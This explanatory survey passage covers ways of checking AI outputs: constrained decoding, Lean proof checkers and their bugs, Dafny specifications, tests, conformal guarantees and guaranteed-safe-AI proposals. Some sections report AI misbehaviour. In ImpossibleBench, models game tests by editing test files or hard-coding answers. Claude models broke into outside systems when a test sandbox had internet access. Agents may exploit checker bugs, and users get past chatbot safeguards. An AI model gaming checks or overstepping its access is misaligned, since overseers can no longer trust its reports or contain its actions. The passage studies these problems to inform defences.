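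Geng and colleagues generated only one output per schema, so an engine that didn't enforce part of a schema could still pass if the model's output happened to satisfy it. The official JSON Schema test suite is stricter because it lists texts that an engine must allow and texts that it must block. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid text in 38 of the 45 categories, while Guidance did so in only one. But Guidance failed to process some schemas in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar.

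An engine that silently drops a rule gives the developer no warning, unlike one that fails to load the schema. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) also reports that other tools often crashed or produced incorrect outputs. The obvious precaution is to run an ordinary schema checker on the finished text, which takes very little time and doesn't rely on the engine.

Enforcing rules need not slow down writing. Guidance took about 6 milliseconds per token on the function-call schemas, compared with 15 for the model alone, because it skips running the model when the schema allows only one possible token. Llama.cpp and Outlines took about 30 milliseconds. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to unconstrained writing, after some preparation for each grammar.

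### Enforcing types in program code

A grammar catches few of the errors in code. When Mündler and colleagues had six open models write programs in the programming language TypeScript, only 6% of the errors that stopped the programs from compiling were errors of grammar. The other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that takes text.

They built a decoder that also enforces these rules. It never lets the model write a partial program that has no well-typed completion. In one example, a model had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. The grammar would allow a closing bracket there. The decoder searches for a chain of operations that turns a number into text and finds `.toString()`, so it allows a full stop but not a closing bracket.

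The search is too slow to run on the whole vocabulary. When Mündler and colleagues tried that, every task exceeded the five-minute limit. Their decoder instead draws one token, checks it, and draws again if it fails. This gives the same probabilities as masking, and the first token passed in 99.4% of cases. With these checks, writing a program took 39% longer on one set of tasks and 52% longer on the other.

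On those two sets, the decoder reduced compilation errors by 75% and 52% when models wrote new programs or translated them from Python. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less. For Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest model, compilation failures among the 636 new programs on the first set fell from 17 to 2, but the pass rate rose only from 79.6% to 81.8%. Without the decoder, about 20% of its programs failed their tests and fewer than 3% failed to compile, so even a perfect decoder of this kind couldn't have fixed most of the failures.

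The decoder supports only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues used it only to rewrite programs that had failed to compile without it. The results therefore don't show how it would affect programs that already compiled.

### Whether format rules harm reasoning

Language models often solve a problem better if they write out their reasoning first, and a strict format can interfere with this. Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that asking models for JSON and similar formats made their reasoning significantly worse, and that stricter formats had a larger effect, according to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026). Geng and colleagues report that Will Kurt, of the company behind Outlines, replied that the study's prompts and schemas were poor. When Geng and colleagues ran their own test with Kurt's prompts, the model did at least as well with every engine as it did unconstrained. One engine, Guidance,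 raised the score on school mathematics problems from 80.1% to 83.8%.

In theory, enforcing a grammar can harm a model's answers when the grammar allows only a fixed list of them, because the model has to work out the answer in the few steps it takes to write it. The 2025 paper *CRANE* proved that a model restricted this way can solve only a limited class of problems, and showed that adding room for reasoning to the grammar can restore the lost ability.

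Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, using the same prompts with and without masking. In the six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Having the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the format recovered most of the loss. Results improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two.

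Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked to use a particular format. But when a mask enforced XML, another data format, the accuracy of one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, fell by 59 points in mathematics. It wrote placeholders that were valid XML, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", where the answer should have been. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training had prepared it only for JSON.

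*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) argues that masking an answer can't do harm if the prompt stays the same and the mask permits the correct answer. The proof is that masking divides the probability of each allowed token by a total that is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall. In the paper's experiments with open models, masking consistently matched or beat unconstrained writing.

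This is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues found, because the two results use different baselines. Suppose the correct answer in the example above is the only valid text that begins with 1. The model writes it 9% of the time without masking and 10% of the time with masking, so masking helps a little. Generate-and-test would produce it 91% of the time.

The proof also assumes that the model has already finished its reasoning, and it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure. When an answer didn't parse, Lee and colleagues looked for it in the text anyway, which probably explains part of the difference between their results and Nguyen's. Their more lenient count is fairer if a person will read the answer, and the strict count is fairer if a program will.

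Both studies support letting the model reason freely and masking only the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that the mask helps most when it includes facts about the task, such as that the answer must have exactly four letters. Such rules raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. Rules about the reasoning were less reliable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

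### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. A parser that reads from left to right can't check the unfinished text because it has gaps. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) presents the first method that enforces grammars as rich as those of JSON and the programming language C++ on such models. As *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) explains, this method accepts a new token only if at least one valid text matches both that token and the tokens already in place.

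For simpler rules, *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* describes a way to choose each round's tokens together, with exactly the right probabilities for that round. These rules can require a particular pattern or count, but they can't handle brackets nested to any depth.

### Masks, tiles and constraint solvers

Masking rules out tokens much as WaveFunctionCollapse rules out tiles, but WaveFunctionCollapse checks only neighbouring cells and can run into a contradiction. A JSON parser can determine exactly whether the text so far can still be completed, so a masked model always has at least one allowed token.

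A constraint solver handles much harder rules because it can undo its decisions. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that some decoders differ only in how far they go back after an error. Masking returns to the token just before the error, ASAp returns to the start of the text, and the paper's own method returns to somewhere in between. ASAp's records of past errors are a little like a solver's nogoods, since both help avoid further failures. But few decoders search all possible texts as a solver searches all possible levels.

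A decoder can enforce a property token by token if it can tell, quickly and from an unfinished text, whether a valid ending exists.

| Property | What the decoder must work out after each token |
|---|---|
| Brackets match and no field is missing | Whether the grammar allows an ending, which a parser can tell quickly |
| A level has exactly one player and rows of equal length | A few running counts |
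| Code follows the rules about types | Whether some chain of operations gives the right type, which is feasible for part of TypeScript |
| A level is solvable | Whether the missing tiles can still leave a route to the exit, which may need a constraint solver |
| A program does what its author wanted | Whether any ending gives such a program, which no general method can tell |
| A statement is true | Facts about the world, which a grammar doesn't contain |

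For the puzzle games in ScriptDoctor, a mask could therefore have guaranteed correct syntax but not solvable levels. Enforcing solvability would mean running a solver for each new tile to check whether the remaining tiles could be filled in to make a solvable level, much as Tanagra's solver fills in a designer's partial level. On a 15-by-15 grid, that is at least 225 calls to the solver. The distortion would also be visible in the levels. Almost any tile would pass the check at first, because the remaining space could still hold a route. A model that tended to build too many walls could keep adding them until only one route was left, and the mask would then force it to leave that route open. Every level would be solvable, but many might consist of a solid block with one corridor along the edge.

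## Experiments with proof checkers and tests on AI-written mathematics and code

Masking can't enforce a property such as truth, but a model can sometimes produce evidence of it, called a certificate, along with its output. For a theorem, the certificate is a proof in a formal language, which a small program called a proof checker can verify step by step. This is the strongest case of generate-and-test because a checker without bugs never accepts a false theorem, so an unreliable model only wastes time.

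### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists developed this arrangement in the 1990s to deal with programs from untrusted sources. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) describe how an operating system can run such a program without monitoring it. The operating system publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may use. The program's supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. The operating system checks the proof once and then runs the program.

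Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes the same mechanism for any host system. The host doesn't need cryptography or outside help, because it doesn't matter who wrote the program or the proof. The supplier has to find the proof, but the host only has to check it, which is easier, much as replaying a playthrough is easier than finding one.

The guarantee covers only the published policy. A program that does nothing at all could come with a perfectly good proof of safety.

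### Large formal proofs in 2026

The largest recent proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics and software. Its proof checker is called the kernel. Most projects build on Mathlib, a library of about 2.5 million lines of mathematics that human experts have checked.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude worked largely autonomously and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes that project and a later run with many more agents. In October the company Axiom Math released a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Axiom's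 *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original human proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages.

| Proof | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | Dozens, with one researcher | 11 days | 13 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000, with no researcher steering | 28.7 hours | About 2 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens, directed by Axiom's staff | 24 days | 43.1 million |

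The two Fermat runs are not directly comparable because the agents in the second run started with 47 lemmas already proved in the first run, a one-sentence sketch of the route to the theorem, and a list of 59 milestones along the way.

Agents can write proofs this long because they can check each piece separately and redo any faulty piece until it passes. Without a checker, even rare mistakes would almost certainly spoil a proof built on 29,500 intermediate theorems, just as small errors ruin machine-learned levels. In the first Fermat project, each statement and its proof had their own file, and a shared graph showed which statements the agents still had to prove. Earlier attempts without the graph had failed because the agents lost track of the project.

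The checker applies the same standard to proofs written by people. Axiom had to depart from the published proof of the classification in 34 noteworthy places while translating it, and also found many minor errors. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their proof avoids the problem by a different route.

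Mathematicians already believed both of those theorems. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was open until November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check on university servers. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second checker accepted the 1.5 million declarations they depend on. People knew that the theorem was true well before they had a readable explanation of why. Rubinstein began writing one, but its second version runs to 265 pages and still rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

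### Reading the statement

A proof checker confirms that a statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). At first glance, this line of Lean looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
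```

The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This is false in Lean because its natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

This specification is one line long, and anyone who can read Lean can correct it, but others are much longer. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions missing from Mathlib. The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, including those of most of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. AI wrote these definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved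 it.

That is good evidence against some mistakes but not others. If a faulty definition had left one of the 26 groups off the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker than intended and no harder to prove.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a mistake of the second kind. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misleading version requires only that subtracting the even number from the sum of the primes gives zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one also gives zero, so 3 + 3 minus 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the statement for 20. The same pair works for every even number from 6 upwards. All six proof checkers in an online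 tool correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true. Testing actual numbers immediately exposed the problem, as the pair gave the right sum for only one of 999,998 even numbers, the number 6.

The Riemann hypothesis was easier to confirm because its statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a short file that contains only this statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools then found the statement identical to the theorem that Alpöge's library proves, so nobody had to read the 17 million lines to know what they proved.

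Readers also need to check that the Lean code covers the result they care about. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In around 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

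A valid Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem doesn't show that the argument in the accompanying paper is sound. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can blow up, and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The mismatch doesn't count against the theorem, since a theorem can have several proofs, but it means that readers can't use the Lean proof as evidence for the written steps. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts. If that result is correct, no program can reliably close the specification gap by translating prose into Lean.

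The advice in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, fits this division of labour. They offer basic prompts with which language models can formalise a self-contained paper of up to 150 pages, but they still tell mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements themselves.

### Bugs in the checker

All of this assumes that the checker is correct. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) says that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

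The false proof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker, because the copy in use was a week old and had a different bug. The two bugs happened to overlap. The proof's error was in the one place the kernel did not check, and it was an error that nanoda missed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

Lawrence Paulson, who works on rival proof software, took the incident as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two programs often have different bugs, but because people had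 gone looking for these ones, it doesn't show that nanoda had ever caught an error in a real proof that Lean's kernel had missed.

Lean's developers have since added proof checkers that are themselves verified. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a proof of a false statement if set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still undermine this guarantee, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and had a computer verify that the two versions match. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

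Developers worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of writing a real proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats any unreviewed AI proof as possibly malicious. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone had asked it to.

### Verified programs and weak specifications

Programmers can use proofs to guarantee what code does. This function is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It returns the largest number in a list:

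```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0                                // precondition
  ensures m in a                                  // postcondition
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m  // postcondition
{
  m := a[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < |a|
    invariant 1 <= n <= |a| && m in a
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] <= m
  {
    if a[n] > m { m := a[n]; }
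    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The precondition is what must be true before the function runs, in this case that the list isn't empty. The postconditions are what must be true afterwards, in this case that the result is in the list and nothing in the list is larger. The invariants are hints for the proof that m is the largest of the first n numbers after the loop has processed them.

Dafny turns the function into logical formulas and has a constraint solver look for a counterexample. It checks that the invariants hold when the loop begins, that each round keeps them true, and that they imply the postconditions once n reaches the end of the list. If the solver proves no counterexample exists, the function is correct for every list. If the solver runs out of time, Dafny rejects the function, and this may be a false reject.

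The guarantee covers only what the postconditions state. If a programmer specifies only that a sorting function's output must be in increasing order, Dafny will verify a function that always returns an empty list. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. An impossible precondition is worse, because any function satisfies its specification if no input can meet the precondition.

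*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models write code, specifications and proofs on 189 tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4%, an adequate specification for 51.0% and a successful proof for 3.6%. An adequate specification had to accept right results and reject wrong ones, so one that let a sorting function return an empty list would fail.

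In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models specifications and asked them to write the code and its proof. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the figures can't be used to rank the languages by difficulty. A task counted as a success if the verifier accepted the program, whether or not the specification was a good one.

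The proof rates are badly out of date. Agents that can write 13 million lines of checked mathematics in 11 days are unlikely to fail on 96% of short programming exercises, and con-leche is itself a verified program of practical size. Specifications may have improved too, but better proving doesn't automatically produce better specifications. The checker rejects a wrong proof, so the model can try again, but it raises no error when a specification is too weak.

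### Tests that models learn to pass

Most software comes with tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one. Three tests of `Largest` would catch many mistakes, but a program that stored the three expected answers would pass them all.

Random sampling can at least give an upper bound on how often a generator fails. That bound doesn't hold for a program whose author has seen the tests, because the author can make the program behave well on exactly those inputs.

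Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini built *ImpossibleBench* (2025) to measure how often language models cheat to pass tests. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A solution that followed the instructions would fail, so a model's pass rate was its cheating rate. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version, made from real software bugs. Models edited the test files, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, or changed what it meant for two values to be equal. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, and clearer instructions not to cheat also greatly reduced it.

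These rates apply to tasks that models could pass only by cheating. On an ordinary task, a capable model can usually pass by doing the work, so it has less reason to cheat. GPT-5 has also had several successors, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) still describes AI agents as susceptible to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

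A program that stores the expected answers is a shortcut, like the Refraction solution that used a 1/6 laser source and avoided adding fractions. For Refraction, a solver could rule out every shortcut before anyone played the puzzle. A finite set of visible tests can't rule out every shortcut when the task has more possible inputs than tests, because a table of stored answers always passes.

Programmers have ways to look for weaknesses in their tests in advance. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and reports any change that the tests fail to notice. Because it only tries programs similar to the correct one, it can miss very different failures, such as a program that overwrites the test files. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) generated about 80 times as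 many tests for a popular set of coding problems. Models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%, which means that the original tests had been accepting many wrong programs. Extra tests make it rarer for a wrong program to pass by accident, but to prevent deliberate cheating, the developer has to keep some tests out of the model's reach or ask for a proof.

### Generated puzzles as training problems

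Companies also use checkers to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Procedurally generated puzzles suit this because a generator can make as many as the developer wants, at any difficulty, and an exact checker can score every answer.

Most such collections contain only solvable puzzles, so a model trained on them never has a reason to conclude that a problem has no answer. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated both solvable and unsolvable puzzles. For mazes, their program found every valid path through a solvable maze, put an obstacle at a junction that all the paths shared, and ran a breadth-first search to confirm that no route remained. For a game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24,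 it tried every possible formula. A language model's claim that a puzzle is impossible comes with no proof to check, but the scoring program can still grade the claim because a solver has already determined whether the puzzle has a solution.

A correct solution earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. Correctly declaring a puzzle unsolvable earns 1 point, and wrongly doing so costs half a point. The researchers also rewarded models for admitting that a problem was too hard for them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 637 problems and tested it on 899 others:

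| Problem | Solvable ones solved, before and after | Unsolvable ones recognised, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 81.0%, 94.5% | 17.0%, 99.0% |
| Easy mazes | 32.7%, 96.5% | 55.6%, 98.9% |
| Hard mazes | 13.3%, 65.8% | 64.5%, 89.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 67.9%, 69.6% | 14.8%, 40.4% |

Both columns matter, because a model can recognise every unsolvable puzzle by calling all puzzles unsolvable. A still smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, came close to doing this: after training, it recognised 95.2% of the unsolvable easy mazes and solved none of the solvable ones. The scoring did little to discourage this. Declaring a puzzle unsolvable earns points on average if the model is right more than a third of the time, and 59 of the 159 training mazes (37%) were unsolvable.

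Even after training, Qwen3-4B recognised fewer than half of the unsolvable problems in mathematics, its lowest rate for any type of problem. Mathematics was also the only type whose examples no solver could certify. A language model had added contradictions to competition problems, and language models had checked the altered problems, although people verified those in the final test. Mistakes in the training examples may therefore explain the low rate, but so could the difficulty of competition problems, which are harder than mazes. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

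Peng and colleagues also tried training without the unsolvable puzzles. The model then failed to learn to recognise them, and when they kept the penalty for wrongly declaring a puzzle unsolvable, the model no longer declined to answer any puzzle.

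## How the outputs of large generative models differ from game levels

Large generative models can produce proofs, programs and puzzles, which have exact rules that a program can check. But people also ask them for advice, news and plans, and use them as agents that send messages, edit files and spend money. No designer wrote the rules that decide whether these answers and actions are good. The effects of an answer can depend on who reads it. Some users want the model to fail, and an agent's mistakes can persist after the task ends.

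### Answers about a world nobody has fully modelled

The code of *Super Mario Bros.* determines whether Mario can make a jump, so a program can test a checker's result by replaying the jump in the game. There is no equivalent test for a language model's claim that "you can register to vote until Friday", because its truth depends on the law, the date and the voter's address. A checker can only compare the claim with a record of those facts, and the record may be wrong.

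Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers put common voter questions to seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers given in October about how to vote were outdated or got a stated fact wrong. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Constrained decoding wouldn't have prevented these errors, because a wrong date has the same form as a right one.

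By Gardner's figures, about a third of Claude's answers about voting had errors of this kind, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web.

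Voting rules are a small, well-documented set of facts, so a developer could store every deadline in a table and reject any answer that contradicts it. Answers about those facts would be checked against the table, as levels are checked against a game's rules. The gap between the best and worst services also suggests that many of the errors are avoidable.

A checker of voting advice needs someone to keep its table of election rules up to date. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that these rules differ across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and that the details change with every election cycle. A game's rules change only when its developers change them, but a checker of voting advice can start accepting wrong answers without any change to its code.

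Checking an answer against a table also won't reveal everything wrong with it. In *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) reports a September study in which nearly a third of the answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. An answer can leave out a required step without stating anything false, so the developer would also have to specify what a complete answer contains. Plans are even harder to check, because whether a plan works depends on future events.

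### Harm that depends on the reader

Whether a level is solvable doesn't depend on who plays it, so the specification can be a condition S(y) on the output y alone. But the same advice about painkillers can be safe for one adult and dangerous for another with liver disease. The specification for such advice has to be S(y, c), where c stands for the reader and the circumstances, and the checker usually knows very little about c.

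*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. This avoids modelling all those facts, but it requires a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes.

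Developers also can't know what people will do with an answer. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that the recipient might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to anyone. Even a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, so a perfect test of truth would still miss some misinformation. There are also theoretical limits on what any filter on a model's outputs can guarantee.

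Game designers have a milder version of this problem, since a level that suits an expert may be too hard for a beginner. They usually deal with it by choosing an audience. The developer of a tool for hospital pharmacists can do the same, and can also require the patient's weight, allergies and prescriptions as inputs, which gives the checker much of c. This works much less well for a general chatbot with a billion users.

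The other option is to reject any output that might harm some plausible reader. This leads to more false rejects, and a voter who gets no answer may also miss a deadline. False rejects may also be more common for some users than for others. In the election test, Gardner reports, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

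### Users who look for failures

Someone who starts a new game of *Spelunky* gets a random level and hopes that it works, so a random sample of levels that the developer tests is representative of the levels players will get. But users of a language model choose their own prompts, and some choose them to get an output that the developer wants to prevent.

This undermines any guarantee based on random sampling. Suppose one prompt in a million leads to a forbidden output. If 10,000 ordinary users each send one prompt, the chance that any of them will see such an output is only about 1%. But a user who is looking for one doesn't choose prompts at random, so the one-in-a-million rate is almost useless for predicting how long the search will take. An evolutionary search that exploits a flaw in its checker also homes in on bad outputs, though nobody intended it to.

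Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Safeguards have improved since then. They remain fragile against sophisticated attacks, according to *Second key update*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of an update to the International AI Safety Report.

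Testing on sampled inputs doesn't protect against hostile users, who can search for inputs that fail. If a property is proved for every possible input, an attacker has no failing input to find. This is why proof-carrying code can come from untrusted suppliers. The attacker can still look for harmful outputs that the specification allows, so the proved property has to rule out the harms that matter. When users may be hostile, a proof of one narrow property is probably more useful than a low average failure rate on a broad one.

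### Actions that outlast a mistake

A player in a soft-lock loses some progress and starts again, and *Spelunky* supplies ropes and bombs so that even this is rare. An agent may delete a database, transfer money or publish a password. The agent's designer would like it to satisfy AG EF safe, a formula in the temporal logic that describes soft-locks, which means that whatever happens, the agent can still get back to a safe state. The formula is false if the agent can publish a password, because no later action leads back to a safe state.

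A checker can also test an entire level before anyone plays it, but it has to judge each of an agent's actions before the later ones are known, because each action depends on the result of the last. That judgement relies on assumptions about the agent's surroundings, which can be false. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were meant to have no internet access but had it because of a misconfiguration.

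Engineers can give people who use agents some of the protection that a player gets from being able to restart a level. Backups and version histories let people undo an agent's edits, and a program can hold messages for an hour before sending them or ask a person to approve every payment. If an agent works on a copy of a program, people can discard its mistakes almost as easily as a player can restart. The remaining danger is that the agent is actually changing the original.

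Stopping the agent isn't always safe either. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller can't safely be switched off in traffic. They propose a simpler, trusted backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes verification easier, because the verifier has fewer future events to consider.

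### Learned judges

When nobody can write an exact specification, developers can use a learned judge, a model that reads each output and accepts or rejects it. The system that wrote propaganda posters for a medieval market used several. A learned judge can apply a rule such as "don't ignore the patient's allergies" without a formal definition of every word. It can't guarantee that every output it accepts follows the rule, but developers can measure its error rates by comparing its decisions with people's.

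If a judge accepts six of 200 bad answers that people have collected, its measured false-accept rate is about 3%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 6%. If 90% of the model's answers are good and the judge wrongly rejects a tenth of those, between one in 700 and one in 130 accepted answers will be bad. That rate may be acceptable for film recommendations but too high for doses of medicine.

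People's verdicts are an imperfect standard. If two doctors disagree about whether an answer is dangerous, some of the judge's "errors" are only disagreements. The measured rate also applies only to answers like those in the sample, so a judge that does well on questions about voting may do badly on questions about tax.

Training a model against the judge can raise the judge's false-accept rate, just as searching for high-scoring levels can raise a level checker's. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A developer who trains a model this way should test the judge again on the new model's answers by comparing its verdicts with people's.

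### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods turn a judge's scores into a limit on how often users get a wrong answer. For a chatbot that answers questions about voting, one version works like this:

1. Collect n questions of the kind that users ask. Record the chatbot's answer to each, with a score for how confident the judge is that the answer is right.
2. Have people mark every answer right or wrong. These are the calibration cases.
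3. Choose α, the highest acceptable chance that a user's question gets a wrong answer.
4. Find the lowest threshold that satisfies the formula below, in which w is the number of wrong answers with scores at or above the threshold.
5. From then on, show an answer only if its score reaches the threshold. Otherwise, decline to answer.

(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, at most four wrong answers can still appear, because (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) is exactly 5%. If the chatbot got 14 of the 99 wrong, the developer raises the threshold until no more than four of those 14 answers would still appear. A new question then has at most a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer.

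Adding the new question to the other 99 shows why. Some lowest threshold lets through at most five wrong answers among all 100. The developer's threshold is at least as strict, because it lets through at most four wrong answers from the 99 and perhaps one more from the new question. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the chance that its answer is among the five or fewer wrong ones that pass the lowest threshold is at most 5%.

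The argument holds however bad the judge is. A bad judge gives high scores to many wrong answers, so the developer has to raise the threshold until the chatbot declines most questions. Panigrahy and Sharan found a related conflict in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. Under their strict definitions, a system cannot always match human ability while also never making a false claim and being trusted never to make one, even if it may decline to answer.

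The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the chatbot declines. If it declines half of them, up to 10% of the answers people see could be wrong. The limit also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration questions, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low.

A system can meet an average error limit and still always fail for one group of users. If 4% of the questions are about one state, the system could get all of them wrong and stay within the 5% limit. The developer could calibrate each state separately, but would need enough marked answers for each. Even if none of the confident answers is wrong, a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration questions.

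The assumption most likely to fail is that new questions resemble the old ones. It fails when election law changes, or when a user writes prompts to defeat the judge. Using an AI system can also change the conditions it works in. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, so a safety record from the early years would no longer apply. Conformal methods therefore suit large numbers of similar questions from honest users, and they need recalibrating whenever the facts change.

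### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by 17 researchers, proposes much stronger guarantees. It builds on formal verification, not on research into games, but it is the most ambitious extension of the approach that constraint-based level generators use. Its design has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
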